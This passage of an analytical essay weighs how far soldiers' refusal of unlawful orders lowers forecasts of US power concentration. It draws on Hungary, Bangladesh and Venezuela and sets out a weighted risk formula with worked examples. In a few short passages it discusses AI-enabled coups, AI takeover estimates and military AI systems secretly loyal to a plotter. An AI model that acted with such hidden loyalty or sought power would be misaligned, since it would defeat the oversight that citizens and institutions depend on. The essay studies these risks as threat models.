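| 2011 | Cut parliament from 386 seats to 199, redrew districts and gave district winners a bonus | A smaller parliament costs less | Two-thirds of the seats in 2014 with 45% of the vote |
| 2011–12 | Lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62 | It matched the ordinary pension age | Many senior posts to fill |
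| 2018 | Exempted a merger of pro-government media from competition law | The merger was of "national strategic importance" | Control of local newspapers |
| From 2020 | Governed mostly by decree | The pandemic, then the war in Ukraine | Less need for parliament |

A merger put about 500 Hungarian media outlets under one foundation, according to HotNews.ro's *Căderea lui Viktor Orbán*. Viktor Orbán's government denied pressuring the media and said it met European standards, according to IBC World News' *Orban's media empire crumbles after Hungary election defeat* (2026). In November 2012 the European Union's top court ruled against the government's lower retirement age for judges, but by then the government had filled many of the posts. Scheppele's *How Viktor Orbán Wins* (2022) describes how Orbán's party, Fidesz, kept changing the election rules as the opposition found ways around them.

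None of these steps required troops. A Hungarian colonel who thought the election law unfair had no order to refuse, and if he had spoken against it in uniform, he would have been interfering in politics.

Civilians also found democratic backsliding hard to resist. Bermeo points out that few people will march over district boundaries or voter registration, and that a leader can dismiss protesting judges and journalists as special interests. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard 2021) likewise argues from sixteen cases that small, successive abuses divide and disorient the opposition.

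Scheppele, a legal scholar at Princeton, also lists the step of putting loyalists in charge of the military, the police and the intelligence services, in slides published by the Association of American Law Schools (AALS, 2018). In 2023 Orbán's government retired many senior officers, saying it wanted a younger force. It also replaced the head of the armed forces, who later joined the opposition.

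On 12 April 2026 Orbán lost an election to Péter Magyar, a former member of his own camp. The bonus seats now went to Magyar's party, Tisza, which won a two-thirds majority of its own. Hungary never reached power concentration in the full sense, because an election could still remove the leader.

By August the new parliament had ended the terms of the president and of Polt, who by then headed the Constitutional Court. One amendment set a retirement age of 70 for the court's judges, according to Antena 3's *Construit să dureze la nesfârșit, desființat în câteva luni*. Amnesty International called the plan to remove the president "unacceptable", and Fidesz accused Magyar of autocratic rule, according to Metro Libre's *La ofensiva del Parlamento de Hungría contra la "mafia" de Orban*. Magyar replied that he was carrying out the voters' will. Some of the methods he used to dismantle the captured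 state had also been used to capture it, so a soldier who judged only the legal form of each step could not have told the dismantling from the capture.

In Democracy Paradox's *Kim Lane Scheppele on Hungary's Narrow Path Back to Democracy* (2026), Scheppele said that a new government can restore democratic institutions only if it wins by a huge majority. If Magyar had won narrowly, Orbán's appointees could have stayed in their posts for years.

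### What AI could add without weapons

Orbán still depended on people to read the intercepted messages, choose which tax files to open and write the news. AI could do much of this work, replacing some people who would have objected or talked to a reporter.

Surveillance is the most advanced of these uses. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems already in use. One of them, Sfera, lets passengers on the Moscow metro pay by facial recognition. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Many past protesters also said police had arrested them ahead of major holidays, before any protest had begun.

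The same paper covers Flock Safety, a company whose cameras read licence plates in more than 6,000 American cities. Police have to record a reason for each search, but many entries are too vague for auditors to check. This suggests that a government that wanted to use the cameras against political opponents would already have the equipment, though it doesn't show that anyone is doing so. Oversight can work, however. In Amsterdam, officials scrapped an AI system for detecting welfare fraud after audits of its bias.

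Selective prosecution normally takes many investigators. Suppose a government wants to find an offence committed by each of 1,000 opponents, such as judges, editors and donors. If an investigator needs 200 hours to go through one person's taxes, property records and messages, the job takes about 100 investigators a year, and any of them may notice that every name belongs to an opponent. If AI reduces the human work to 5 hours per person, three investigators are enough. Each case may be lawful by itself, because the person did break a rule. The abuse is in the choice of names, and only those three people and their superiors see the whole list.

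American prosecutors have sometimes been an obstacle to bringing criminal charges against a president's opponents. In September 2025 Erik Siebert, the federal prosecutor for eastern Virginia, lost his job after his office reportedly found too little evidence to charge Letitia James, the New York attorney general who had sued Trump for fraud. His replacement, Lindsey Halligan, a former personal lawyer of Trump's, obtained indictments of James and former FBI director James Comey within weeks. Both denied wrongdoing, and the administration said that nobody was above the law. In November a judge dismissed both cases because Halligan's appointment was unlawful.

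An AI system that drafted such indictments would not have needed replacing. But grand jurors would still have had to approve them, and in February 2026 they declined to indict the six members of Congress over their video to the troops. AI therefore does more to speed up actions that officials can take without a jury, such as investigations, audits and revoking licences or grants, than to secure convictions.

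Ordinary administration depends on people in the same way. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI systems, as long as their owners can control them, don't take bribes, build up power of their own or challenge authority out of conviction. Governments have good reasons to want administrators who don't take bribes, but using AI systems that don't challenge authority also removes the clerk who would ask why only opposition towns are audited.

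Rose Hadshar, one of the researchers behind Forethought's work on coups, thinks power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. In an interview recorded in December 2025, she told Zershaaneh Qureshi that people have always had leverage because others need their labour, and that AI might take this away. She imagines a future United States where elections continue, but small groups inside the parties use AI tools that favour the technology companies to choose the candidates. Hardly anyone has a job, so people vote for whoever offers the best benefits, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. The 80,000 Hours analysis includes a fictional scenario of this kind, in which company executives could seize control openly by 2035 but don't need to.

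Soldiers could not stop this by refusing orders, because nobody would need to give them an unlawful one. But this scenario requires AI that can do nearly all human work, and Hadshar said she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration if AI stopped at its level at the time. Qureshi objected that people would be unlikely to give up political power they had fought for, and that almost everyone, including some of today's elites, would lose out. Hadshar thinks people would keep the vote but it would stop mattering. She also expects people to rely on AI to follow events, so whoever controlled the AI could make the change hard to notice. This possibility matters little for a forecast that ends in 2028 but a good deal for one that runs to 2045.

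### What happens to the army in the meantime

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes two ways the security forces connect a government to its people. A government that badly mistreats its soldiers, or the part of the population they come from, risks that the soldiers will overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI weakens both connections by automating the security forces and letting a state detect unrest and break it up early.

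Surveillance can weaken both without any automated forces. Soldiers often refuse after crowds show them that the leader is in trouble, so a government that keeps crowds from forming also removes that signal. It can monitor officers too. In the earlier screening example, if AI raised the accuracy from 80% to 95% by reading officers' messages and records, the chance that all five commanders obeyed would rise from 10% to 56%. Nobody has shown that AI can predict refusal that accurately, and officers who knew about the monitoring would write more carefully.

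### Why the unlawful order comes late

In a self-coup, soldiers receive the shocking order on the first night, while the existing judges, legislators and generals are still in office. When South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024, for example, lawmakers could still vote to lift it. In a gradual takeover, the leader may not need force until he has lost an election or faces protesters who refuse to leave, and by then he has had years to replace those officials.

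The same officer could sensibly refuse the order in the first year and obey it in the tenth. Under the earlier formula, the officer with some scruples refuses in the first year if she puts the leader's chance of failure above 30%. Suppose that by the tenth year the leader controls the military courts, which raises her punishment for refusing (*a*) from 10 to 15. A loyal constitutional court has also approved the order, which lowers the burden on her conscience from obeying (*c*) from 4 to 2. She now refuses only if she puts his chance of failure above 52%, and she has less reason to expect him to fail.

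The numbers are invented, but every change makes her more likely to obey, even though her character hasn't changed. She also has fewer people to turn to. The lawyer she consults passes her question up to someone the leader appointed. No independent legislature can tell her that the order is void, and parliament may even have made it lawful.

### Bangladesh, August 2024

Bangladesh is hard to reconcile with the view that military refusal fails when it comes late. Sheikh Hasina had been prime minister since 2009. In 2011 her parliamentary majority abolished the system under which a neutral caretaker government ran elections. The main opposition party boycotted the 2014 and 2024 elections and accused her party of rigging the 2018 election, which her government denied. Critics believed she controlled the courts and the election commission.

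In July 2024 students in Bangladesh protested against a quota that reserved government jobs for descendants of independence war veterans. Police and ruling-party supporters attacked them. The government shut down the internet, declared a curfew and sent the army onto the streets. Detectives detained six student coordinators and released a video of them calling off the protests, but the protests continued. The UN human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people died between 1 July and 15 August, most of them shot by the security forces.

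About 90 people died on 4 August alone. Reuters later reported that the army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, met his generals online that evening and decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew. He told Hasina's office that his soldiers could not carry out the lockdown. Huge crowds walked into the capital the next day, and Hasina fled to India. Waker announced an interim government, and the economist Muhammad Yunus took charge of it three days later. The main opposition party won the election of February 2026.

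Hasina had appointed Waker, whose wife is her cousin, only six weeks before she lost power, so choosing a commander for loyalty did not save her. Waker could also speak for the whole army, so no officer had to guess what the others would do.

Other facts make refusal look less decisive. The army had already helped to enforce the curfew, and hundreds of people had died by the time Waker refused. He may have concluded that Hasina would lose power anyway, as Singh's theory would suggest. The UN's human rights chief has said that his office warned the army it might lose its role in peacekeeping missions, which earn it money and prestige, though the army denied receiving a warning. Most plausibly, the crowds made Hasina's fall likely and the army's refusal made it quick. Without that refusal, many more people would probably have died on 5 August, and she might have stayed in power.

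### When late refusal can reverse a takeover

In Venezuela, by contrast, elections did not reverse the concentration of power. Writing in late 2015, Bermeo cited the opposition's winning a legislative supermajority as a sign that voters can take power back while elections remain competitive. Judges loyal to President Nicolás Maduro then blocked the legislature's laws, and in 2017 they briefly took over its powers. Security forces put down months of protest, in which more than 100 people died, and the generals stayed with Maduro. In 2024 the opposition published tally sheets from most polling stations, which showed that it had won the presidential election. Maduro claimed victory, and the defence minister declared the armed forces' loyalty. Maduro remained in power until American forces captured him in January 2026.

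Venezuela's generals ran state companies and feared prosecution under a new government, while Bangladesh's army could expect to keep its position without Hasina. Late refusal therefore seems most likely to work when senior officers have little to lose from the leader's fall, and when a crowd or an election result has shown everyone that he has lost public support. American generals would meet the first condition better than Venezuela's did, because their pay and pensions don't depend on one president. But a president who has spent years choosing them may have promoted people who fear his successor.

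AI surveillance would narrow this opening. Hasina's detectives detained six coordinators and the protests went on, but a system that had mapped everyone's contacts might have identified the few hundred people who were bringing in the other protesters. It might also have shown her, weeks earlier, which generals had doubts. On the night of 4 August that information would have come too late, because she would have needed troops willing to arrest the head of the army. Surveillance helps a leader most in the years before a crisis, while he can still replace people routinely. It probably can't close the opening completely as long as humans make the arrests and command the units, but automated forces could.

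### The time that a slow takeover leaves

Defenders of military refusal can reply that the army protects a democracy even when nobody asks it to do anything. A leader who expects soldiers to refuse an order to close the legislature has to take power slowly, which gives his opponents years to sue, organise and campaign. It also gives him more time to make mistakes. *Democracy in Trouble*, which pairs democracies that survived such leaders with similar ones that didn't, found that the leaders in the surviving democracies lost office because they made serious mistakes.

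Arithmetic supports the reply. If a leader who has tilted the rules still has a 20% chance of losing each election, he has a 59% chance of losing at least one of the next four. Orbán won three elections under his own rules and lost the fourth. If control of information cuts the risk to 5% per election, that chance falls to 19%. The value of the extra time therefore depends on whether AI makes voters easier to influence.

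The Hungarian case doesn't prove that the army provided that time. Orbán had a majority that could amend the constitution, and he may never have considered using force. But he left office when he lost, at a point when staying would have meant giving orders that soldiers and police might have refused.

American institutions would make a slow takeover harder than it was in Hungary. Amending the Constitution takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, the states run elections, and nobody can win the presidency more than twice. A president who wanted to stay longer would have to defy that limit openly or rule through a loyal successor. Defying it openly would come closer to giving soldiers an order they recognise as unlawful, but ruling through a successor would not. Voters also took both houses of Congress from the president's party in November 2026, less than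 two years into his term.

The reply is weaker if AI speeds up the takeover. 80,000 Hours warns that very fast progress could make election cycles too slow to have much influence. Orbán took about two years to place loyalists across the Hungarian state, and his opponents took fourteen more to remove him. If AI systems could do equivalent work in a few months, a president or company might finish it between congressional elections.

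## How much refusal should change a forecast

A forecaster should lower an estimate to allow for military refusal only if the estimate doesn't already account for it. Few published estimates make this clear, so she first has to work out whether each one does.

### Published estimates

Davidson's 10% estimate for an AI-enabled coup in the United States covers the next 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's page for its interview with him, *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. He told Filan that he thinks an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for themselves, is about as likely.

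Other estimates cover the collapse of American democracy from any cause. The Authoritarian Warning Survey has polled scholars about this since 2017. In May 2017, 68 scholars gave an average 11% chance of breakdown within four years, according to The Monkey Cage's *A new expert survey finds warning signs* (2017). Protect Democracy's *Authoritarian Threat Index* now shows 19.2% without a date, but the figure is from November 2022, according to Protect Democracy's *About the Authoritarian Threat Index*.

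In July 2026 Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, asked 568 political scientists how likely each of four descriptions was to fit the United States in 2032 (*A Partial Democratic Rebound?*, 2026). *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible* (2025), an online collection of forecasts, includes a figure for 2030 from forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus.

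| Who gave the estimate | When | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | August 2025 | An AI-enabled coup in the US, within about 30 years | 10% |
| Scholars in the Authoritarian Warning Survey | November 2022 | Democratic breakdown within four years | 19.2% |
| Metaculus forecasters | October 2025 | The US is not a democracy by 2030 | 25% |
| Bright Line Watch's experts | July 2026 | In 2032, the US has unfair elections and weak checks on power | 27% |
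| Bright Line Watch's experts | July 2026 | In 2032, voters can't remove those in power, who face no real checks | 8% |

Of these forecasters, only Davidson discusses whether soldiers would refuse, and he gives no probability. Scholars in the Authoritarian Warning Survey rate six kinds of threat, including attacks on the press and political violence, but not the loyalty of the armed forces. Bright Line Watch counts political use of the military as a sign of erosion and doesn't treat soldiers as a check. A commenter on the online collection also considered refusal without giving a probability. He expected a president to rely on loyal groups, such as National Guard troops from Republican states and immigration officers, so that the rest of the military would have to coordinate against them.

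The events also differ a great deal. Scholars in the 2017 survey used their own definitions of breakdown, which didn't have to mean full dictatorship, according to Protect Democracy's *May 2017 Democracy Index Survey Results* (2017). In July 2026, 41% of Bright Line Watch's experts thought the United States already had unfair elections and weak checks. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way also think the country became a "competitive authoritarian" state in Trump's second term, according to McFaul's *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break* (2026). Only the 8% event in the table is close to power concentration, because a country with unfair elections can still vote its leader out, as Hungary did.

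A forecaster could try to convert a broader estimate into one for power concentration. The online collection cites an analysis by V-Dem, a research institute that rates democracies, in which 73% of episodes of democratic decline since the mid-1990s later reversed. If the same share of American breakdowns reversed, the 25% estimate for 2030 would become about 7%. But many countries in V-Dem's analysis recovered while they were still democracies, and AI could make a decline harder to reverse, so 7% is probably too low.

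The estimates are rough as well. Bright Line Watch has found that its experts tend to be too pessimistic, and it corrects some of their forecasts accordingly. Prices on betting markets can also make unlikely events look more likely than traders believe. Suppose the price implies a 5% chance of an event four years away, and a trader thinks the true chance is 1%. She can bet 95 cents against the event to win 5 cents, a return of about 1.3% a year. Unless the market pays interest on her stake, a savings account would probably pay more, so she doesn't make the bet that would help lower the price.

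Democracy indexes and ratings can't serve as starting estimates because they don't measure the probability of breakdown. Metaculus and Bright Line Watch built an index from forecasts of 39 events that could harm democracy. Its expected level for 2027–2028 fell from 47% in late 2025 to 39%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*. The 39% isn't the chance that democracy ends, since one of the events is a president granting clemency to at least ten people with ties to him. V-Dem's rating of American democracy fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* (2026), but that rating describes current conditions.

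### The formula

Refusal can lower the risk only where a leader needs soldiers, and only if it works when they are needed. To calculate how much it lowers the risk, a forecaster multiplies three numbers for each route to power concentration and adds up the results:

proportional cut in risk = sum over all routes of (w × n × q)

- **w** is the route's share of the risk without refusal. The shares add up to 1.
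- **n**, the need for soldiers, is the share of attempts on that route that can't succeed unless human service members obey unlawful orders.
- **q** is the chance that refusal works where soldiers are needed.

The last number is itself a product of four chances:

q = chance that service members recognise the order as unlawful × chance that enough of them refuse together × chance that the leader can't replace them with other people × chance that refusal comes in time

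A forecaster should estimate each of the four chances assuming that the earlier steps have gone well. For example, she should estimate the chance that enough troops refuse given that they already think the order is unlawful. If she doesn't assume this, she counts confusion about the order's legality as an obstacle twice.

The four chances also rise and fall together, because an army with good lawyers and independent commanders is likely to do better at every step. Suppose a forecaster thinks two kinds of army are equally likely. In one, all four chances are 0.95. In the other, the chance that enough troops refuse together is 0.65, and the other three chances are 0.85. Multiplying the averages gives a q of 0.58, while working out q for each army and then averaging gives 0.61, a gap small enough to ignore in a rough forecast.

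An order to stay in barracks is usually lawful, so n should not include attempts that need only the army's inaction. Davidson made a similar point about military AI systems in a conversation with Filan. He thought that if 10% were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough.

The effect of replacing soldiers with machines belongs in n, because a leader who can use robots no longer needs soldiers to obey. The effect of replacing them with other people, such as more compliant officers or federal agents, belongs in q. Lowering both numbers because of the same robots would count their effect twice.

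### Worked examples

Suppose the risk without refusal is 10%. The inputs below are illustrative.

| Route | w | Risk without refusal | n | Risk that depends on soldiers | Risk that refusal removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-coup | 0.2 | 2 points | 0.9 | 1.8 points | 1.05 points |
| Gradual takeover | 0.6 | 6 points | 0.1 | 0.6 points | 0.35 points |
| Automated seizure | 0.2 | 2 points | 0.1 | 0.2 points | 0.12 points |
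| Total | 1 | 10 points | | 2.6 points | 1.5 points |

The last column uses a q of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.58, which lowers the risk from 10% to about 8.5%. If refusal always worked (q = 1), the risk would still be 7.4%, because 7.4 of the 10 percentage points come from attempts that don't need soldiers to obey unlawful orders.

The values for n reflect how much each route depends on soldiers. A self-coup nearly always needs them, a gradual takeover needs them only late, if at all, and a takeover in which machines do the fighting needs only a few.

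The values in q are fairly generous to refusal:

- Troops would recognise an order to drag legislators out of their chamber more easily than most unlawful orders, which is why recognition gets 0.9. An order to guard a ballot warehouse would deserve much less.
- The 0.8 for refusing together is the least certain, because troops gave divided answers in surveys and officers watch one another before they act. Lowering it to 0.5 would leave the risk at 9.1% instead of 8.5%.
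- The 0.9 for replacement reflects how few officers the known dismissals have reached. It should be lower for a plan that needs only a few willing units near Washington.
- The 0.9 for timing suits a self-coup, where the shocking order comes on the first night. It is too high for a gradual takeover, where the order may come after the leader controls the courts.

A forecaster can give each route its own q. Lowering q to 0.3 for the gradual takeover alone gives a risk of 8.7%. This correction has little effect because few gradual takeovers depend on soldiers.

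The choice of w matters far more. Suppose she thinks a self-coup is the main danger and sets w at 0.7 for self-coups, 0.2 for gradual takeovers and 0.1 for automated seizures. Refusal then lowers the risk to 6.2%. If automation cuts the need for soldiers in a self-coup from 0.9 to 0.3, refusal lowers the risk only to 8.6% under the same weights.

| Main danger | Share of the risk that depends on soldiers | Risk left if q is 0.58 | Risk left if q is 1 |
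|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual takeover | 26% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Self-coup | 66% | 6.2% | 3.4% |
| Self-coup, after automation | 24% | 8.6% | 7.6% |

A forecaster who expects a president to close Congress by force should therefore subtract nearly 4 points, and one who expects him to pack the courts should subtract about 1.5. The trend Bermeo found since the Cold War supports the second expectation. But a president who is running out of time, or who has just lost an election, may no longer be able to take power gradually.

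The example with automation also understates the danger because it keeps the risk without refusal at 10%, when a president who no longer needed soldiers might be more willing to try to seize power.

### Attempts that never happen

Military refusal also deters leaders from trying to seize power, and they are more likely to try where this check is weak. Judging refusal only by the attempts that happen is therefore misleading.

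Suppose there are 1,000 cases in which a leader might want to seize power, half in countries with a strong military check and half in countries with a weak one. Where the check is strong, leaders attempt a power grab in 2% of cases, and the check stops 90% of attempts. Where it is weak, leaders try in 20% of cases, and the check stops 20% of attempts. These figures are also illustrative.

| | Strong check | Weak check | All cases |
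|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Attempts | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Attempts that refusal stops | 9 | 20 | 29 |
| Successful power grabs | 1 | 80 | 81 |

Soldiers would stop an attempt in 55% of the 1,000 countries, but refusal stops only 29 of the 110 actual attempts, or 26%. The rate is lower because most attempts happen where leaders have reason to think they will succeed.

For the same reason, the 26% understates the value of refusal. If there were no military check, and leaders tried in 20% of cases everywhere and always succeeded, there would be 200 successful power grabs instead of 81. Refusal therefore prevents 119. Soldiers stop 29 of these, and the other 90 are never attempted, so about three-quarters of the benefit comes from deterrence.

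The right figure depends on how the forecaster reached her starting estimate. If she asked how likely a president is to try, given the army he has, her estimate already includes deterrence. She should then set q at 0.26, because a president who tries has probably found some weakness in the check. In the worked examples, this would lower the risk from 10% to only 9.3% if the main danger is gradual takeover, and to 8.3% if it is a self-coup. If she instead started from a world in which no leader worries that soldiers will refuse, she should also count the attempts that deterrence prevents.

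Some leaders whom the army deters will take power slowly instead. If 30 of the 90 deterred leaders did so and half of them succeeded, refusal would prevent 104 power grabs, not 119. A forecaster who credits refusal with deterring self-coups should therefore shift some of that risk to gradual power grabs.

The gap between 55% and 26% also depends on leaders being able to tell strong checks from weak ones. If they couldn't, they would try equally often in both kinds of country, and refusal would stop 55% of attempts. Real leaders can tell to some degree. Trump held back in June 2020 after Esper and Milley objected, whereas Yoon went ahead in 2024 without enough support. Replacing officers can give a leader better information as well as more compliant troops, because he learns who objects.

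Bright Line Watch's researchers come closest to separating attempts from successes. They asked experts how likely six acts were, such as suspending habeas corpus (the right to challenge a detention in court), and how each would end if it happened. Experts and other forecasters put the chance that a president announces such a suspension in 2027–2028 at between 4% and 11%. If he did, the experts thought there was a 60% chance that it would take effect for at least a day.

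The researchers found no clear relationship across the six acts between how likely an attempt was and how likely it was to succeed. This is weak evidence against deterrence, because the acts differ in many other ways, including how much a president would gain from them. A better test would compare the same act in countries with strong and weak checks.

People also find such questions hard to answer. Forecasters asked to assume an attempt should picture the kind of president who would make one and the conditions under which he would dare. They can easily picture the present situation instead, and the researchers suspect that some of their experts did. FutureSearch, an AI forecasting system, explicitly made this mistake in one of its written explanations.

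### Counting the same soldiers twice

The base rate of successful power grabs in past democracies already reflects military refusal, so a forecaster who starts from it should not lower the estimate again for ordinary refusal.

Suppose leaders seized power in 5% of comparable past cases, and refusal had cut the risk by 15%, as in the first worked example. Without refusal, the rate would have been about 5.9%. A forecaster who takes 15% off the observed 5% counts the effect of refusal twice and gets 4.25%, which is too low.

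She should adjust the base rate only for differences between the United States today and the countries it comes from:

forecast = observed rate × (1 − cut in the US today) ÷ (1 − cut in the comparison countries)

If refusal is as effective in the United States as it was in the comparison countries, the two cuts are equal and the forecast stays at 5%. If it is less effective, the forecast goes up. For example, if refusal cut the risk by 38% in the past, as in the self-coup example, but automation has reduced that cut to 14%, the forecast rises from 5% to about 7%. So a forecaster who starts from past cases may well raise her estimate after considering military refusal.

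The same problem arises with studies of rich democracies. Przeworski and colleagues found in 1997 that no democracy had ever failed where income per person was above $6,055 in 1975 dollars (roughly $36,000 today). *Democratic Resilience in the United States* puts American income per person at $89,678 now, and cites newer studies that found very low rates of breakdown in rich countries with long democratic histories. Those countries had loyal armies, independent courts and experienced parties, so a forecast that starts from their record already includes the effects of all three.

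A forecaster may still doubt that the United States belongs with the stronger democracies, given how far its V-Dem rating fell in 2025. If she groups it with weaker democracies, she should use their higher base rate and then consider whether American soldiers are more likely to refuse than soldiers there were. That comparison could justify lowering her forecast substantially, though American officers are trained to defer to civilian leaders, which counts against doing so.

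Davidson's 10% estimate needs different treatment because he didn't derive it from past cases and he expects machines to do much of the soldiers' work. If n is 0.1 on every route and q is 0.58, accounting for refusal lowers his estimate from 10% to 9.4%.

The estimates from Bright Line Watch and the Authoritarian Warning Survey are overall judgements by political scientists, who presumably know that American soldiers tend to be loyal, though nobody can tell how much weight each of them gave to that. A forecaster should leave these estimates unchanged unless she has a specific reason to think the experts overlooked something, such as the effect of automation, in which case she would raise them.

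Refusal also overlaps with other checks, as it did with the legislature in Seoul. Many people make their estimate by imagining a president who has already overcome Congress and the courts. Officers would then have no ruling or vote to point to, so q should be lower than on the first night of a self-coup.

### When to change n and q

New evidence about refusal should change one input at a time, and the forecaster should decide which one before she looks at the result. Otherwise she can count a single event three times, by lowering n, lowering q and raising the starting estimate.

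| Observation | Input | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Police, federal agents or the Guard begin to use armed autonomous machines in American cities | n | Down, strongly |
| One headquarters can launch, supply and repair a fleet of armed machines with a small crew | n | Down |
| Congress requires military AI to refuse orders such as detaining legislators, and independent tests show that it does | n | Up |
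| The president dismisses officers or lawyers because they questioned whether an order was legal | q | Down |
| Federal agencies train large new forces to control crowds | q | Down |
| Courts or Congress approve a president's extraordinary powers before he uses them | q | Down |
| Congress protects service members who refuse doubtful orders | q | Up |
| Leaders of both parties in Congress tell troops that an order is unlawful | q | Up |
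| A unit openly refuses an unlawful order at home and its commander keeps the job | q | Up, strongly |
| Troops carry out a mission at home after a final court order against it | q | Down, strongly |
| Troops carry out another deployment whose legality is still in dispute | q | Almost no change |

The last observation, like the Los Angeles deployment, deserves little weight. The reason for a dismissal also matters, because firing a general over a leak is much less informative about refusal than firing one for asking a legal question.

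Some developments change w instead. If AI lets a government investigate its opponents and run its agencies with far fewer officials, gradual takeover becomes easier and makes up more of the total risk. Refusal then reduces the total risk by a smaller proportion, even if soldiers are as willing to refuse as before.

The inputs also depend on how long the forecast runs. In a forecast that ends in 2028, the automated route should have a w close to zero and the self-coup route should have a high n. In one that ends in 2045, n should fall each year unless Congress limits what the machines may do.

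An example shows how much one dramatic event should change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the army is reliable. She expects enough troops to refuse together 95% of the time if it is reliable and 50% of the time if it is not, which gives the overall 0.8 chance of refusal used in the worked examples. Then the Supreme Court orders the National Guard out of a city, the president tells the troops to stay, and they do. She thinks a reliable army would have obeyed the president 30% of the time and an unreliable one 80%. Her probability that the army is reliable should therefore fall from 67% to about 43%, and her probability that enough troops would refuse together should fall from 80% to about 69%.

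Her probability that the army is reliable falls from 67% to 43%. The chance that enough troops refuse together falls from 0.8 to 0.69, and q falls from 0.58 to 0.51. The risk that remains after refusal rises from 8.5% to 8.7% if gradual takeover is the main danger, and from 6.2% to 6.7% if a self-coup is.

Those changes are small because they keep the starting risk at 10%, but an event like that should raise it a great deal. A president who defies the Supreme Court has shown that he is willing to break the law openly and that the Court can't stop him. A leading forecaster on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, said he would need to see something like open defiance of the Supreme Court before putting the chance of an authoritarian takeover above 5%, according to a reader's comment on the online collection of forecasts.

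The November 2026 midterms should also change a forecast's starting risk. In *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms*, Langfitt (2026) reports that Brendan Nyhan, co-director of Bright Line Watch, said experts had widely expected prominent Republicans to deny the results and that this hadn't happened. Levitsky credited the lawyers who challenged the administration and the judges who often blocked it. The White House dismissed the story as ridiculous and said Trump had done more than any other president to ensure free and fair elections.

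Ian Bremmer, a political analyst, had predicted that Trump couldn't overturn the midterm results. In GZERO Media's *The blue wave was even bigger than we expected* (2026), he named state control of elections and sceptical courts among the checks that prevented it. The midterms didn't test military refusal, so they give little reason to change n or q.

The midterm results give reason to lower an estimate made before November, at least for the next two years. Levitsky expects Trump to keep trying but to have less success, because he is weaker and Democrats will control Congress. A forecast that runs beyond 2028 should fall by less. Nyhan thinks voters were rejecting Trump's handling of the economy and the Iran war more than his treatment of democracy, so a more popular president might not face the same resistance. In July, Bright Line Watch's experts expected their rating of American democracy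 to fall from 60 to 49 out of 100 by 2032 if a Republican with Trump's endorsement wins the presidency, and to rise to 72 if a Democrat does.
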